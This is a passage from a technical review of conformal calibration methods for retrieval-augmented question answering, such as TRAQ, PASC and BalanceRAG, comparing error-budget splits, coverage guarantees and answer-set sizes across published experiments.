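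The set contains a correct answer with probability at least 1 − α if the question is answerable, and "I do not know" with at least the same probability if it isn't. Averaging over the two groups gives at least 1 − α for all questions, whatever their proportions. (The published proof reverses one inequality, but the argument works.) If 80% of questions are answerable and α = 0.10, the 90% guarantee consists of 72% correct answers and 18% "I do not know", so the user doesn't get more correct answers than before.

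The extension is hard to use as described because the classifier needs the gold passage as input, which is unknown in a live system. The system could run the classifier on every kept passage and add "I do not know" if any of them triggers it, but with 15 passages there would be many chances for a false alarm. The extension also deals only with the generator's failures, so the guarantee still doesn't cover questions whose gold passage is missing from the top 20.

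As with other forms of abstention, the guarantee doesn't limit how often "I do not know" appears. So how often a system adds this label, and how often it is right to, matter as much as coverage.

Azizi tested systems that sample answers first and then decide whether to add an abstention label, without needing a gold passage. On average across 29 combinations of model and dataset, with a 90% coverage target, the best detector added the label to 45.9% of questions. In 56.9% of those cases, none of the sampled answers was correct. Coverage was 92.4%, counting the label as right in such cases. A simpler rule, based on a standard estimate of the total probability of unseen answers, reached 98.9% coverage, but it added the label to 87.8% of questions, which makes the label nearly useless as a warning.

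*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) places the abstention label last in the ranked list of sampled answers and calibrates how many entries to return. The probability of a "silent miss", a set with neither an acceptable answer nor the label, is then at most α. However, questions with few distinct answers are more likely to get the label, although agreement among samples usually suggests that the model knows the answer. If the calibrated number is three, for example, every question with only one or two distinct answers gets the label.

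### Coverage in the original experiments

Li and colleagues tested TRAQ on BioASQ and three general question-answering datasets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD. They used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, both long since superseded, as generators. They split each dataset's 1,000 selected questions into 300 for calibration, 300 for choosing the error budget and 400 for testing. They repeated this with five random seeds, for coverage targets from 50% to 90%.

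Coverage was close to target for both the passage sets and the answer sets. With samples of this size, a stage's measured coverage varies by about 2 percentage points between splits by chance alone, and the averages were closer to the targets with 20 seeds. The PAC versions were almost always above target. These results support the theory for questions that meet the two conditions. A newer generator would change p and the size of the sets, but not the guarantee for those questions.

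Li and colleagues reported two figures for the whole pipeline. The first is the share of questions whose passage set contains the gold passage, multiplied by the share whose gold-passage answer set contains a correct answer. They present this product as the coverage that comes from gold passages alone, and on average it met the targets. But unless the two stages succeed independently, the product differs from the share of questions on which both succeed. If each stage succeeds on 95 of 100 questions, the product is 90.25%, while the share on which both succeed can be anything from 90% to 95%. Obscure questions are probably hard for both stages, which would put the true share above the product.

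The product of the two rates is also a weak test. Whenever both stages meet their own targets, the product is at least (1 − α_Ret)(1 − α_LLM), which is more than 1 − α, so it adds no evidence beyond the two separate rates. Counting the test questions on which both stages succeed would have measured the joint rate directly.

The second figure, the share of questions for which the final union contains a correct answer, is the one that matters to users. It was above the target most of the time. Li and colleagues say this is because the generator may write the correct answer even without a relevant passage. In the Judy Garland table, James Mason would stay in the set if the gold passage were removed, because his name also appears in 3 of the 30 answers from the biography. The proof counts a missing gold passage as a failure even though the user would still get the right name.

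There are at least three other likely causes. The union bound counts a question twice when both stages fail on it, since, as Kotte notes, the bound ignores any dependence between the stages' scores. A group's share of 30 samples can take only 30 values, so many calibration scores tie, and ties can push coverage above the target. The correctness rule, Rouge-1 above 0.3, is also loose enough that a union of answers from around 15 passages has many chances to contain an accidental match, which raises measured coverage without helping the user.

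### Answer sets with newer models

No published work seems to replicate TRAQ itself with current models. The closest recent system is MiCP, which *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests with Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini. MiCP searches up to three times before it answers. It samples 15 answers after each search, groups them by meaning, and returns every group, from any round, that passes a calibrated threshold. If it reaches the last round, it may also add "Can't Answer", a label that Zhou and colleagues trace to TRAQ.

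MiCP calibrates its answers on the filtered passages that the generator actually receives, rather than on gold passages alone. This avoids the mismatch between calibration and deployment that would arise if TRAQ's threshold were applied to a shared prompt. On Natural Questions, TriviaQA and three multi-hop datasets, coverage met or exceeded the target for nearly all permitted error rates from 5% to 25%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that tied frequencies pushed coverage slightly above the target. Under their guarantee, "Can't Answer" counts as correct when none of the sampled answers is, so meeting a 90% target doesn't mean that 90% of the sets contain a correct answer.

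Multiple-choice tests avoid the sampling problem because the correct answer is always among the candidates. *URAG* (2026) builds conformal answer sets for RAG systems from such a fixed list of options. It calibrates on the final scores and accounts for retrieval only through them, so a bad passage leads to a less certain score and usually a larger set. This makes it useful for comparing RAG systems, but its coverage figures don't apply to open-ended questions.

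## Dividing the error budget and the growth of answer sets

TRAQ's guarantee holds for any division of the error budget between the retriever and the generator, but the division changes how many answers the user has to read. Li and colleagues report that sets at 90% coverage with an even split contain an average of 6 to 123 distinct answers, depending on the dataset and the generator.

### Why each stage must be stricter than the pipeline

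If three stages each succeed 90% of the time and fail independently, all three succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%. To raise the overall success rate to 90%, each stage would need coverage of 0.9^(1/3), or 96.5%. The union bound, which doesn't assume independence, requires 96.7%. For two stages, the figures are 94.9% and 95%. Proving that the stages are independent would therefore lower the requirement for each stage by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

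Kotte tested a three-stage pipeline that finds names in a text, links them to a knowledge base and assigns each one a type. Calibrating every stage at 90% gave 86.5% coverage for the whole pipeline, and giving each stage a third of the error budget gave 93.4%. The 86.5% is weak evidence that errors compound across stages. The name-finding stage alone covered only 86.0% of the test sentences, but 90.2% when Kotte pooled the calibration and test sentences and reshuffled them. This suggests that most of the shortfall came from differences between the two samples. A simulation with six stages gives clearer evidence of compounding, because coverage fell to about 53%, which matches 0.9^6.

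### Four causes of growth

Answer sets grow because of stricter thresholds, extra passages that each bring their own answers, slack in the union bound, and the margin that a PAC guarantee adds. The effect on the thresholds is easy to calculate for TRAQ, which uses 300 calibration questions:

| Guarantee | Threshold for each stage | Calibration scores above it |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, α = 0.10 | 271st smallest score | 29 |
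| Two stages, 0.05 each | 286th smallest score | 14 |
| Two stages, 0.05 each, PAC with 90% confidence | 292nd smallest score | 8 |

With the PAC guarantee, a few unusually hard calibration questions determine the threshold. The threshold can then be much looser than most questions require, which makes the answer sets larger for every question.

A looser retriever threshold adds passages, and each added passage contributes answers of its own. Merging duplicates only partly offsets this growth, because different irrelevant passages tend to produce different wrong answers. Li's workshop paper *TRAC* gives the example of a system asked when Spanish Town became Jamaica's capital. The answer set contained the reference answer, 1534, along with eight other years between 1655 and 1962, "eighteenth century" and several versions of "I don't know".

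The union bound adds to the growth of answer sets when both stages fail on the same questions. The pipeline then fails less often than the budget allows, so tighter thresholds would have produced smaller sets and still met the target.

### Splitting a budget of 0.10

Suppose the total budget is 0.10 and a team compares three splits. A larger retriever share means fewer passages, but it leaves less for the generator, so each passage contributes more answers. The numbers of passages and answers here are invented:

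| Retriever share | Generator share | Passages kept | Answers added per passage | Set size before merging | Answers generated, at 30 per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 12 | 1.2 | 14.4 | 360 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 6 | 1.5 | 9 | 180 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 120 |

All three splits guarantee 90% coverage. Raising the retriever's share from 0.02 to 0.05 halves the number of passages and increases the answers per passage by a quarter, so the answer set shrinks by 37.5%. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.08 removes a third of the remaining passages but doubles the answers per passage, so the set grows by a third.

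At the best split, moving a little budget either way no longer shrinks the set. Let M(a) be the average number of passages when the retriever's share is a, and A(b) the average number of answers per passage when the generator's share is b. If the set size is roughly M(a) × A(α − a), the condition is

M′(a) / M(a) = A′(α − a) / A(α − a).

At the best split, a small addition to either stage's share of the error budget would reduce that stage's count by the same percentage. If the percentages differ, the stage with the larger percentage reduction should get more of the budget. This condition is only approximate because duplicates merge. The best split can also lie at an extreme, where one stage has the smallest share that still gives a finite threshold.

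The split that gives the smallest set can require more generated answers than other splits. In the example, the even split gives the smallest set but requires 180 generated answers, compared with 120 for the split that gives the retriever 0.08.

### How TRAQ chooses the split

TRAQ searches for a good split using Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the set sizes measured so far and uses its predictions to choose the next split to try. Li and colleagues reserve 300 questions for this search, which has four steps:

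1. Propose shares for the retriever and the generator, and rescale them so that they add up to α.
2. Compute both thresholds on the optimisation questions.
3. Build the answer sets for the same questions and measure their average size.
4. Update the Gaussian process with the result, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

TRAQ keeps the split with the smallest average size and then computes the final thresholds on 300 different calibration questions. Only the thresholds change from round to round, so the search can reuse the same generated answers.

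Bayesian optimisation seems more elaborate than a two-stage pipeline needs. With 300 questions and α = 0.10, the two thresholds can leave at most 28 scores above them in total. There are only 29 ways to divide those 28 between the stages, so a team could try them all. Bayesian optimisation would be more useful for a pipeline with many stages.

The search needs questions separate from the calibration questions. The smallest sets often come from thresholds that are too strict by chance, so choosing the smallest sets on the calibration questions would favour splits whose true coverage is too low. Liang, Zhu and Barber discuss Yang and Kuchibhotla's worst-case bound on this loss of coverage in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024). For a choice among 29 predictors with 300 calibration examples, the bound allows coverage to fall by about 10 percentage points. The loss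 in TRAQ would probably be much smaller, because neighbouring splits have nearly the same thresholds, but the original guarantee would no longer apply.

*Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) gives the corresponding rule for its method, which chooses a predictor for each question. The choice may depend on the question but not on the calibration data, so it cannot be made by comparing set sizes computed from the calibration thresholds.

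TRAQ keeps the data separate, so it uses only half of its 600 labelled questions to set the final thresholds. Liang and colleagues' method instead corrects for the selection without a separate sample, and it produced smaller prediction sets than data splitting.

Tuning can also put most of the budget into a stage with unreliable calibration. Kotte's best tuned split gave 0.09 of the 0.10 to name-finding, the stage that had fallen short on the test sentences. The whole pipeline's coverage was 83.4% with this split and 93.4% with the even split.

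### Set sizes in TRAQ's experiments

With the error budget split evenly, Li and colleagues' answer sets on BioASQ grew from 2.4 distinct meanings at 50% coverage to 5.0 at 80% and 10.3 at 90%. The last 10 points of coverage added about twice as many meanings as the previous 30. Adding the PAC guarantee at 90% coverage roughly doubled the set size, to 21.3.

The table shows the average number of distinct meanings per set. The figures after ± show the spread across five random seeds.

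| Dataset and generator | Even split, 50% | Even split, 90% | Optimised, 90% | Even split, 90% with PAC | Optimised, 90% with PAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ, GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 10.3 ± 1.1 | 8.9 ± 2.0 | 21.3 ± 0.8 | 16.3 ± 4.9 |
| Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 | 3.2 | 12.2 ± 1.5 | 10.3 ± 2.7 | 23.6 ± 0.6 | 16.7 ± 4.6 |
| TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 | 2.0 | 5.8 ± 0.4 | 5.9 ± 0.6 | 7.8 ± 0.3 | 7.2 ± 0.9 |
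| SQuAD, GPT-3.5 | 3.5 | 14.1 ± 0.4 | 12.6 ± 2.1 | 25.9 ± 0.5 | 21.3 ± 5.6 |
| Natural Questions, Llama 2 | 5.0 | 15.6 ± 1.7 | 14.2 ± 1.9 | 25.0 ± 6.5 | 21.5 ± 1.6 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 2 | 4.5 | 122.6 ± 53.4 | 117.9 ± 51.2 | 157.2 ± 7.7 | 145.2 ± 8.0 |
| SQuAD, Llama 2 | 5.1 | 18.0 ± 2.0 | 15.1 ± 1.9 | 23.7 ± 2.2 | 21.9 ± 2.7 |

Li and colleagues report that optimisation made the sets 16.2% smaller on average. This figure covers only the 80% and 90% targets, where the gains were usually largest, and combines 18.1% for GPT-3.5 with 14.2% for Llama 2. The plain average of the 28 comparisons in their tables at those targets is about 14%.

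The gains for GPT-3.5 range from none on TriviaQA to 29% on Natural Questions with the PAC guarantee. Llama 2 has one larger reduction, from 71.3 to 29.3 meanings on TriviaQA at 80% coverage with the PAC guarantee. But the spread of the even-split figure was 60.7, so one or two unlucky samples may account for most of the difference.

Optimisation also made the set sizes less predictable with GPT-3.5. On BioASQ with PAC, the spread was 0.8 for the even split and 4.9 for the optimised one. The optimised spread is probably larger because the chosen split depends on which 300 questions the search uses. A team that tunes once could therefore gain much more or much less than the average. Without PAC, the average gain on BioASQ was 1.4 meanings, smaller than the spread of the optimised set sizes.

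For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, the average size of the optimised sets jumped from 15.1 meanings at 80% coverage to 117.9 at 90%. Li and colleagues attribute the large sets to wide variation in the model's confidence in correct answers, which led to a low confidence threshold. Confidence is the share of 30 samples that give an answer, so once the threshold falls to one sample, every distinct answer enters the set. A set of over 100 answers is of little use to a reader, even with valid coverage.

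### Small calibration sets

Each stage needs a share of the error budget of at least 1/(n + 1) to have a finite threshold. With n = 30, the minimum is 1/31, or about 0.032. A single stage with a budget of 0.05 can use the largest of the 30 scores as its threshold. But if two stages get 0.025 each, both shares are below the minimum and both thresholds are infinite. No other split of 0.05 gives both stages finite thresholds, because together they need at least 2/31, or about 0.065.

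Splitting an error budget of 0.05 evenly between two stages gives each stage 0.025, or 1/40, which requires at least 39 calibration questions. The PAC version requires 119 if each stage must reach its target with 95% confidence. Tuning the split takes additional labelled questions. If a team has 60 and uses half of them to choose the split, the remaining 30 are too few to calibrate for a total budget of 0.05.

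In Xu and colleagues' two-stage method for search engines, each stage's permitted risk must similarly exceed a minimum of 1/(n + 1). The second-stage loss also depends on the first-stage threshold, so if they choose both thresholds on the same queries, the second-stage guarantee holds only in the limit of a large calibration set. Restoring a finite-sample guarantee requires dividing the calibration data, which roughly doubles the minimum if the parts are equal. TRAQ avoids this problem because it calibrates the generator on gold passages, which don't depend on the retriever's threshold.

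Sets can be larger than necessary even when the thresholds are finite. In Kotte's three-stage pipeline with an even split, 200 calibration examples gave sets averaging 1.27 candidates and coverage of 96.4%. With 1,000 examples, the average was 1.08 and coverage was 93.4%, closer to the 90% target. Part of the difference comes from rounding, because each stage's 0.033 share of the error budget leaves 5 of 200 scores above the threshold (2.5%) but 32 of 1,000 (3.2%).

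### The cost in model calls

Computing the thresholds takes almost no time. Kotte calibrated on 1,000 examples in less than 0.3 milliseconds. Nearly all of TRAQ's computation goes into generating answers, about 450 per question, with 30 samples for each of 15 passages.

*AB-RAG* (2026) puts the evidence passages into one prompt and samples three answers to estimate the model's confidence, so a basic run over 200 questions takes about 600 calls. TRAQ would need 150 times as many if it made a separate call for each answer.

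Some providers return several answers to one request, which reduces the number of calls. *TRAC* requested 40 answers at a time and made about 17 requests per question. At the prices in *AB-RAG*, $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, 450 separate calls with 200-token prompts and 10-token answers would cost about 11 cents per question. Fifteen requests that each return 30 answers would cost under 3 cents if the provider charges for the prompt only once per request.

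Tuning adds a one-off cost. To compare splits, TRAQ needs answers from every passage that any of the splits might keep. For 300 optimisation questions, with up to 20 passages per question and 30 samples per passage, this is at most 180,000 answers, or about $45 with separate calls at the same prices. In a busy system, the total cost of answering new questions would soon exceed this.

To account for cost, a team can also add a penalty for each passage to the set size, since TRAQ's search accepts any measure of performance. This would favour giving the retriever a larger share of the error budget.

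### Combining p-values instead of splitting the budget

With the union bound, the system checks each passage and each answer against separate thresholds. *TRAC* treats this as one case of global testing, which combines several statistical tests into a single decision. A candidate passage's p-value is roughly the share of calibration gold passages that scored at least as badly, so a p-value of 0.04 means that about 96% of gold passages scored better. Answers get p-values in the same way, and the system removes a passage–answer pair if its combined p-value is too low.

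*TRAC* compared the union bound with the harmonic mean p-value,

p̄ = 1 / (w_Ret / p_Ret + w_LLM / p_LLM),

where the two weights add up to 1. For two tests and α = 0.10, it removes a pair when p̄ is below 0.079. Strong evidence for an answer can now partly make up for a poor passage. With equal weights, p-values of 0.045 and 0.60 give p̄ = 0.084, so the pair stays. An even split of the budget would remove it, because 0.045 is below 0.05. The opposite can also happen. A pair with two p-values of 0.06 passes both separate thresholds, but its harmonic mean is only 0.06.

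The experiment used Natural Questions with GPT-3.5, 516 calibration questions and a 90% target:

| Method | Coverage | Distinct wordings | Groups by Rouge score | Requests per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union bound, even split | 91% | 22.3 | 6.2 | 16.7 |
| Union bound, tuned | 90% | 20.4 | 5.9 | 17.3 |
| Harmonic mean, equal weights | 92% | 23.3 | 6.5 | 18.3 |
| Harmonic mean, tuned | 91% | 21.5 | 6.1 | 18.6 |

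The union bound gave smaller sets and needed fewer requests than the harmonic mean. With equal weights, the harmonic mean can accept passages with p-values down to 0.041, so the system has to query more passages than with an even split, which stops at 0.05. The harmonic mean's guarantee is also weaker because it holds only asymptotically. Li and colleagues kept the union bound for TRAQ.

Tuning reduced the number of distinct wordings by about 8% but slightly increased the number of requests. It had a larger effect at an 80% target, where the tuned union bound cut the number of groups from 5.7 to 4.4.

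### How loose the union bound is in practice

The union bound counts an input twice when both stages fail on it, so the bound is looser when shared failures are more common. If two stages each fail on 5% of inputs, the bound is 10%, but the pipeline's actual failure rate is 9.75% if the failures are independent and 5% if they always coincide.

In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Zhenpeng Li (2026) measured this in a network intrusion detection pipeline where a language model first classifies the traffic and then identifies the attack variant. With a budget of 0.10 split evenly, the average failure rate was 7.3% across six models and two datasets.

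The datasets behind this average differed widely. On one, the correlation between the two stages' failures was close to zero and the pipeline failed on 9.7% of inputs, almost the whole budget. On the other, the correlation averaged 0.58 and the failure rate was 4.8%. A correlation of 0.58 alone would reduce the rate only to about 7%, so the individual stages must also have failed less often than their shares of the budget allowed.

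The correlation seems to come from inputs that are hard for any model. On the second dataset, it was 0.51 with different models in the two stages and also 0.51 in a rerun with the same model in both. It disappeared when Zhenpeng Li shuffled the inputs between stages. Obscure questions could have the same effect in RAG, but the correlation was near zero on the first dataset, so a team can't assume this for every pipeline.

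A team can measure the slack by checking both stages on fresh labelled questions and computing an upper confidence bound on the pipeline's failure rate. This takes a large sample. In Zhenpeng Li's experiment, audits of 397 and 109 inputs on the two datasets gave an average upper bound of 12.4%, worse than the 10% that the union bound already guaranteed. With 3,500 and 1,376 inputs, the average fell to 8.6%. An audit can support a stronger claim about the existing answer sets, but using the slack to make them smaller requires calibrating the stages jointly.

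## Calibrating the whole pipeline at once

Splitting the error budget wastes part of it whenever the retriever and the generator fail on the same questions. Calibrating one score for the whole pipeline can avoid this. The score can be that of the final answer alone or a combination of the scores from every stage.

### Calibrating only the final answer

The simplest method is to fix the retriever, any passage filter, the prompt and the generator, then run the complete pipeline on every calibration question. Each question contributes the nonconformity score of its correct answer, given the passages the pipeline retrieved. The threshold is the score at the usual conformal rank.

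For the Judy Garland question, the pipeline might put a passage about the 1954 film and two distractors into one prompt and sample 30 answers. If "James Mason" appears in 6 of them, the question contributes a score of −0.20. If the retriever misses that passage and Mason's name never appears, the score is infinity, and computing it doesn't require establishing which stage failed.

The error budget doesn't have to be divided between stages, because the rank argument requires only one exchangeable score per question, however many steps produce it. With 300 calibration questions and α = 0.10, the threshold is the 271st smallest score, whereas TRAQ with an even split uses the 286th at each stage. A question on which retrieval and generation both fail counts as one failure, and a correct answer generated without the gold passage counts as a success. The method also works with prompts that mix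 several passages, which TRAQ's proof doesn't cover. However, it can't recover correct answers that were never sampled, so the threshold is infinite if 30 or more of the 300 questions have no correct answer among the samples.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses this design to filter unsupported claims out of answers. The generated responses and claim scores stay fixed, and only the final filtering threshold changes as the target varies from 80% to 95%. Each experiment randomly splits 60 questions into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, and averages results over 100 such splits. With 30 calibration questions and a 90% target, the true coverage of a single calibrated system has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, which the averaging hides. The random splits also make calibration and test questions exchangeable by construction,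 so average coverage should meet the target even if the 60 questions are nothing like those of real users.

Calibrating only the final answer gives no guarantee about the retrieved evidence. The generator may produce the correct answer, that James Mason was in the film, from its training even when all the retrieved passages are about the 1976 remake. The answer set counts as a success because it contains the correct answer, but a reader who checks the passages will find no support for that answer.

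The final score also doesn't show which stage failed. Suppose two pipelines each fail on 10 of 100 questions. In one, the retriever missed the gold passage all ten times, and in the other it found the passage every time. Their calibration scores could be identical, even though the first pipeline needs a better retriever and the second a better generator.

Calibrating the whole pipeline at once also makes maintenance harder, because a new retriever can change every final score and the team then has to rerun the whole pipeline on the calibration questions. TRAQ calibrates its generator threshold on gold passages, so that threshold stays valid when the retriever changes.

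### One threshold for the largest stage score

PASC, the method that Kotte proposed in May 2026, keeps a guarantee for every stage without splitting the error budget. It relies on a simple equivalence. If all K stages use the same threshold q, then

s₁ ≤ q, s₂ ≤ q, …, s_K ≤ q all hold exactly when max(s₁, s₂, …, s_K) ≤ q.

Each calibration example therefore contributes only its largest stage score. Every stage uses the same threshold, which is the usual conformal quantile of these maxima. All stages then succeed together with probability at least 1 − α.

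The table shows an invented calibration set of five questions for a two-stage pipeline:

| Question | Score of gold passage | Score of correct answer | Larger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With α = 1/3, the rank is 6 × 2/3 = 4. The fourth smallest value in the last column is 0.60, so both stages use a threshold of 0.60. An even split would give each stage α = 1/6 and a rank of 6 × 5/6 = 5, so the thresholds would be the largest scores in each column, 0.70 for passages and 0.90 for answers. Both are looser than 0.60. The joint threshold is tighter here because question 5 is the hardest for both stages, and taking the maximum counts it only once.

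The same idea would work for TRAQ. Each calibration question would contribute the larger of its gold passage's score and the score of the correct answer generated from that passage. This would remove the need for the union bound and leave the rest of TRAQ's proof unchanged. The guarantee would still be somewhat conservative, because a missing gold passage would count as a failure even when another passage supplied the right answer.

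TRAQ's scores would first need a common scale. A passage with an inner product of 80 has a nonconformity score of −80, while an answer that appears in 6 of 30 samples scores −0.20. The answer's score is therefore always the larger of the two. If the common threshold were −0.10, the guarantee would hold, but the passage filter would keep every passage with an inner product of at least 0.10, which in practice means all 20.

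One remedy is to replace each score with its percentile among scores from a separate set of questions. The percentiles must not come from the calibration questions, because the method would then treat those questions differently from the new one. Even with percentiles, a common threshold divides the error budget in one particular way, and another division might give smaller sets. A team can change the division by multiplying one stage's scores by a factor before taking the maximum, provided it chooses the factor on separate data.

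### How strong the evidence for PASC is

Kotte names RAG as a use for PASC but tested no RAG system. The experiments use the pipeline for finding, linking and typing names. The table compares PASC with an equal split of the error budget:

| Calibration sentences | Target | Equal split: coverage | Equal split: set size | PASC: coverage | PASC: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 96.5% | 1.083 | 96.4% | 1.083 |
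| 1,000 | 90% | 93.4% | 1.083 | 96.4% | 1.083 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 88.7% | 1.083 | 76.6% | 1.011 |
| 500 | 90% | 93.9% | 1.142 | 93.4% | 1.122 |
| 200 | 90% | 96.4% | 1.271 | 93.4% | 1.122 |

Kotte's main result is PASC's 3-point lead at a 90% target with 1,000 calibration sentences. This is an odd success because, without ties, PASC's average coverage should be within 0.1 points of 90%. Its actual coverage of 96.4% suggests that something other than the theory determined the result. PASC also had exactly the same coverage at the 95% target. Tied or tightly clustered scores are a likely cause, since the entity-typing scores cluster near 0.01 and 0.77 and PASC chose the same threshold in every split. The lead disappears with 200 and 500 calibration sentences, although PASC's smaller sets and closer match to the target are arguably better evidence in its favour.

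At the 80% target, PASC covered only 76.6%. Kotte attributes this to PASC working best at stricter targets, but its guarantee should hold at every target. Chance and differences between the calibration and test sentences may account for some of the shortfall, since the name-finding stage alone also fell short, at 78.6%.

A more basic problem is that the theorem requires the score of the correct label at each stage, but the implementation, as Kotte describes it, uses the scores of the tag the model predicted and the candidate it ranked first. If so, "coverage" is the share of sentences on which the models were confident enough, and a confident mistake counts as covered. This would help explain how coverage could differ by 3 points between methods with identical average set sizes.

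The experiment also involves little interaction between stages. Kotte sorted the test sentences into fifths by how hard they were for the name-finding stage. At the 90% target, every failure fell in the hardest fifth, whichever method set the thresholds. Name-finding therefore seems to have caused nearly all the failures, which makes the experiment a poor test of a method for combining several stages. The theorem is sound, but nobody has yet measured its practical advantage in RAG over splitting the budget.

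### Separate limits for retrieval and ranking

A joint threshold treats failures at every stage alike, but a team may want a different limit on failures at each stage. Xu and colleagues developed a method for this in search engines. The retrieval stage keeps documents that score at least 1 − λ. The ranking stage then rescores those documents with a slower, more accurate model and keeps the ones that score at least 1 − γ. Raising λ or γ is more cautious because it keeps more documents.

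The retrieval loss is the share of relevant documents missed. The ranking loss weights the j-th most relevant document in proportion to 1/log(j + 1), so missing a more relevant document adds more to the loss. With three relevant documents, missing the most relevant one adds 47% of the maximum loss and missing the third adds 23%.

Xu and colleagues give two reasons for controlling retrieval as well as ranking loss. If retrieval finds too few relevant documents, no ranking threshold can meet the limit on ranking loss, because the ranker can't keep a document it never received. If retrieval returns everything, ranking takes too much computation.

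Their strictest method builds on learn-then-test. With m candidate values for each threshold and a permitted error probability of δ, it works as follows:

1. Test every λ at level δ/m, and keep those that pass the test for the retrieval limit.
2. For each λ kept, test the values of γ against the ranking limit, from the most cautious to the least, also at level δ/m. Stop at the first failure.
3. Among the pairs that passed, choose the one with the smallest final document sets.

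With m = 20 and δ = 0.10, each test uses a level of δ/m = 0.005. A plain union bound over all 400 pairs would allow only 0.00025 per pair. The fixed order permits the higher level because the procedure cannot accept any unsafe γ without first accepting the earliest unsafe one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ/m.

Xu and colleagues also offer two methods based on conformal risk control, which limit the average loss. The guarantees differ:

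| Method | Retrieval limit | Ranking limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential tests | Holds in finite samples, with probability at least 1 − δ | Holds in finite samples, with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Risk control, same queries for both thresholds | Holds in finite samples, on average | Holds only as the number of queries grows without limit |
| Risk control, separate queries for each threshold | Holds in finite samples, on average | Holds in finite samples, on average, under an extra assumption |

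The extra assumption is that the team knows in advance a value of λ cautious enough for every query to meet the ranking limit. Xu and colleagues didn't know such a value for their datasets and estimated one from calibration queries, so the finite-sample guarantee doesn't strictly apply to their results.

On MSLR, a web-search dataset, the experiment set limits of 10% for retrieval and 20% for ranking. The ranking loss was 17.2% with sequential tests, 20.06% with risk control on shared queries and 19.7% with separate queries. The final sets contained 60.2, 57.5 and 58.3 documents, respectively. On a Yahoo dataset, risk control on shared queries gave a ranking loss of 20.14%. Both overshoots are tiny, and on MSLR the sequential tests avoided one with sets only about 5% larger than those from shared queries.

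The retrieval limit had little effect on MSLR. With risk control on shared queries, the retrieval loss was 0.5%, far below the permitted 10%. The selection step minimised only the number of final documents, so it tended to pass almost everything to the ranker. Xu and colleagues suggest adding the number of retrieved documents to this objective if ranking takes a lot of compute.

No language model wrote answers in these experiments. In RAG, a loss for wrong answers could replace the ranking loss, but extra passages can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so this loss can rise at more cautious settings. Xu and colleagues propose replacing each loss with the worst loss at any more cautious setting. A question would then count as a failure if any larger passage set led to a wrong answer, which could be very conservative. Without this change, the sequential tests would still be valid because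 each one concerns a single pair of thresholds, but they might stop too early.

*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sets a series of thresholds for several risks in order of priority. Its main algorithm uses exchangeability to guarantee all the risk limits simultaneously, and in the paper's experiments each risk came close to its target. The method would be a natural candidate for a pipeline with separate limits on missing evidence, wrong answers and, say, harmful content.

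### Retrieving only when the model is unsure

All these methods run retrieval for every question, even when the generator already knows the answer. Jia, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *BalanceRAG*, calibrate a system that tries the model alone first:

1. The model answers from memory. If its uncertainty is at most t₁, the system returns this answer.
2. Otherwise, the system retrieves four passages and the model answers again. If the new uncertainty is at most t₂, the system returns the new answer.
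3. Otherwise, the system abstains.

The uncertainty score is the semantic entropy of 20 sampled answers, which is high when the samples spread over many meanings. The procedure guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, the error rate among returned answers is at most α.

Calibrating one threshold at a time requires the direct answers and the RAG answers to meet the error limit separately. Suppose the limit is α = 0.10, and a pair of thresholds returns 100 direct answers with 12 errors and 100 RAG answers with 7. The direct answers exceed the limit, but the system's overall error rate is 9.5%. BalanceRAG therefore tests pairs of thresholds.

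For each pair, it counts the accepted answers in the calibration data, M, and the errors among them, K. The p-value is P(Binomial(M, α) ≤ K), the probability of seeing K or fewer errors if the true error rate were exactly α. With 50 accepted answers and α = 0.10, the p-value is 0.005 for no errors, 0.034 for one and 0.112 for two.

The pairs form a grid, and BalanceRAG moves its testing budget δ across it. Suppose δ = 0.10 and the starting pair makes one error in 50 answers. Its p-value is 0.034, which is below 0.10, so it passes. In the simplest version, its budget is then split equally between two neighbours, so 0.05 goes to the pair with a looser t₁ and 0.05 to the pair with a looser t₂. If the first neighbour has a p-value of 0.03, it also passes, and 0.025 moves to each of its own neighbours. If the second has a p-value of 0.112, it fails and its budget stays there. A failed pair can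 still pass later if it receives enough budget from other pairs.

Reusing the budget is valid because accepting a safe pair is not a mistake and uses up none of it. Until the first mistake, the total budget assigned to unsafe pairs never exceeds δ, which limits the probability of accepting any of them to δ. A union bound over a grid of 100 pairs would allow only 0.001 for each, and even a pair with no errors in 50 answers would fail.

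Jia and colleagues choose the starting pair on 40% of the calibration data and test the pairs on the rest. If the starting pair fails, no other pair receives any budget. Among the pairs that pass, the system uses the one that accepts the most answers.

### BalanceRAG against simpler methods

Jia and colleagues tested eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, all small by current standards. The test sets contained roughly 3,200 questions for TriviaQA, 2,100 for SQuAD and 900 for Natural Questions. The table gives the average number of correct answers returned with Llama 3.1 8B. "None" means a method found no acceptable thresholds.

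| Dataset and error limit | Model alone | RAG for every question | Stage-by-stage calibration | BalanceRAG | BalanceRAG's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 11% | 1,780 | 2,036 | 1,849 | 2,288 | 9.9% |
| SQuAD, 11% | None | 1,803 | None | 1,784 | 10.1% |
| Natural Questions, 15% | 158 | 734 | 698 | 709 | 13.2% |

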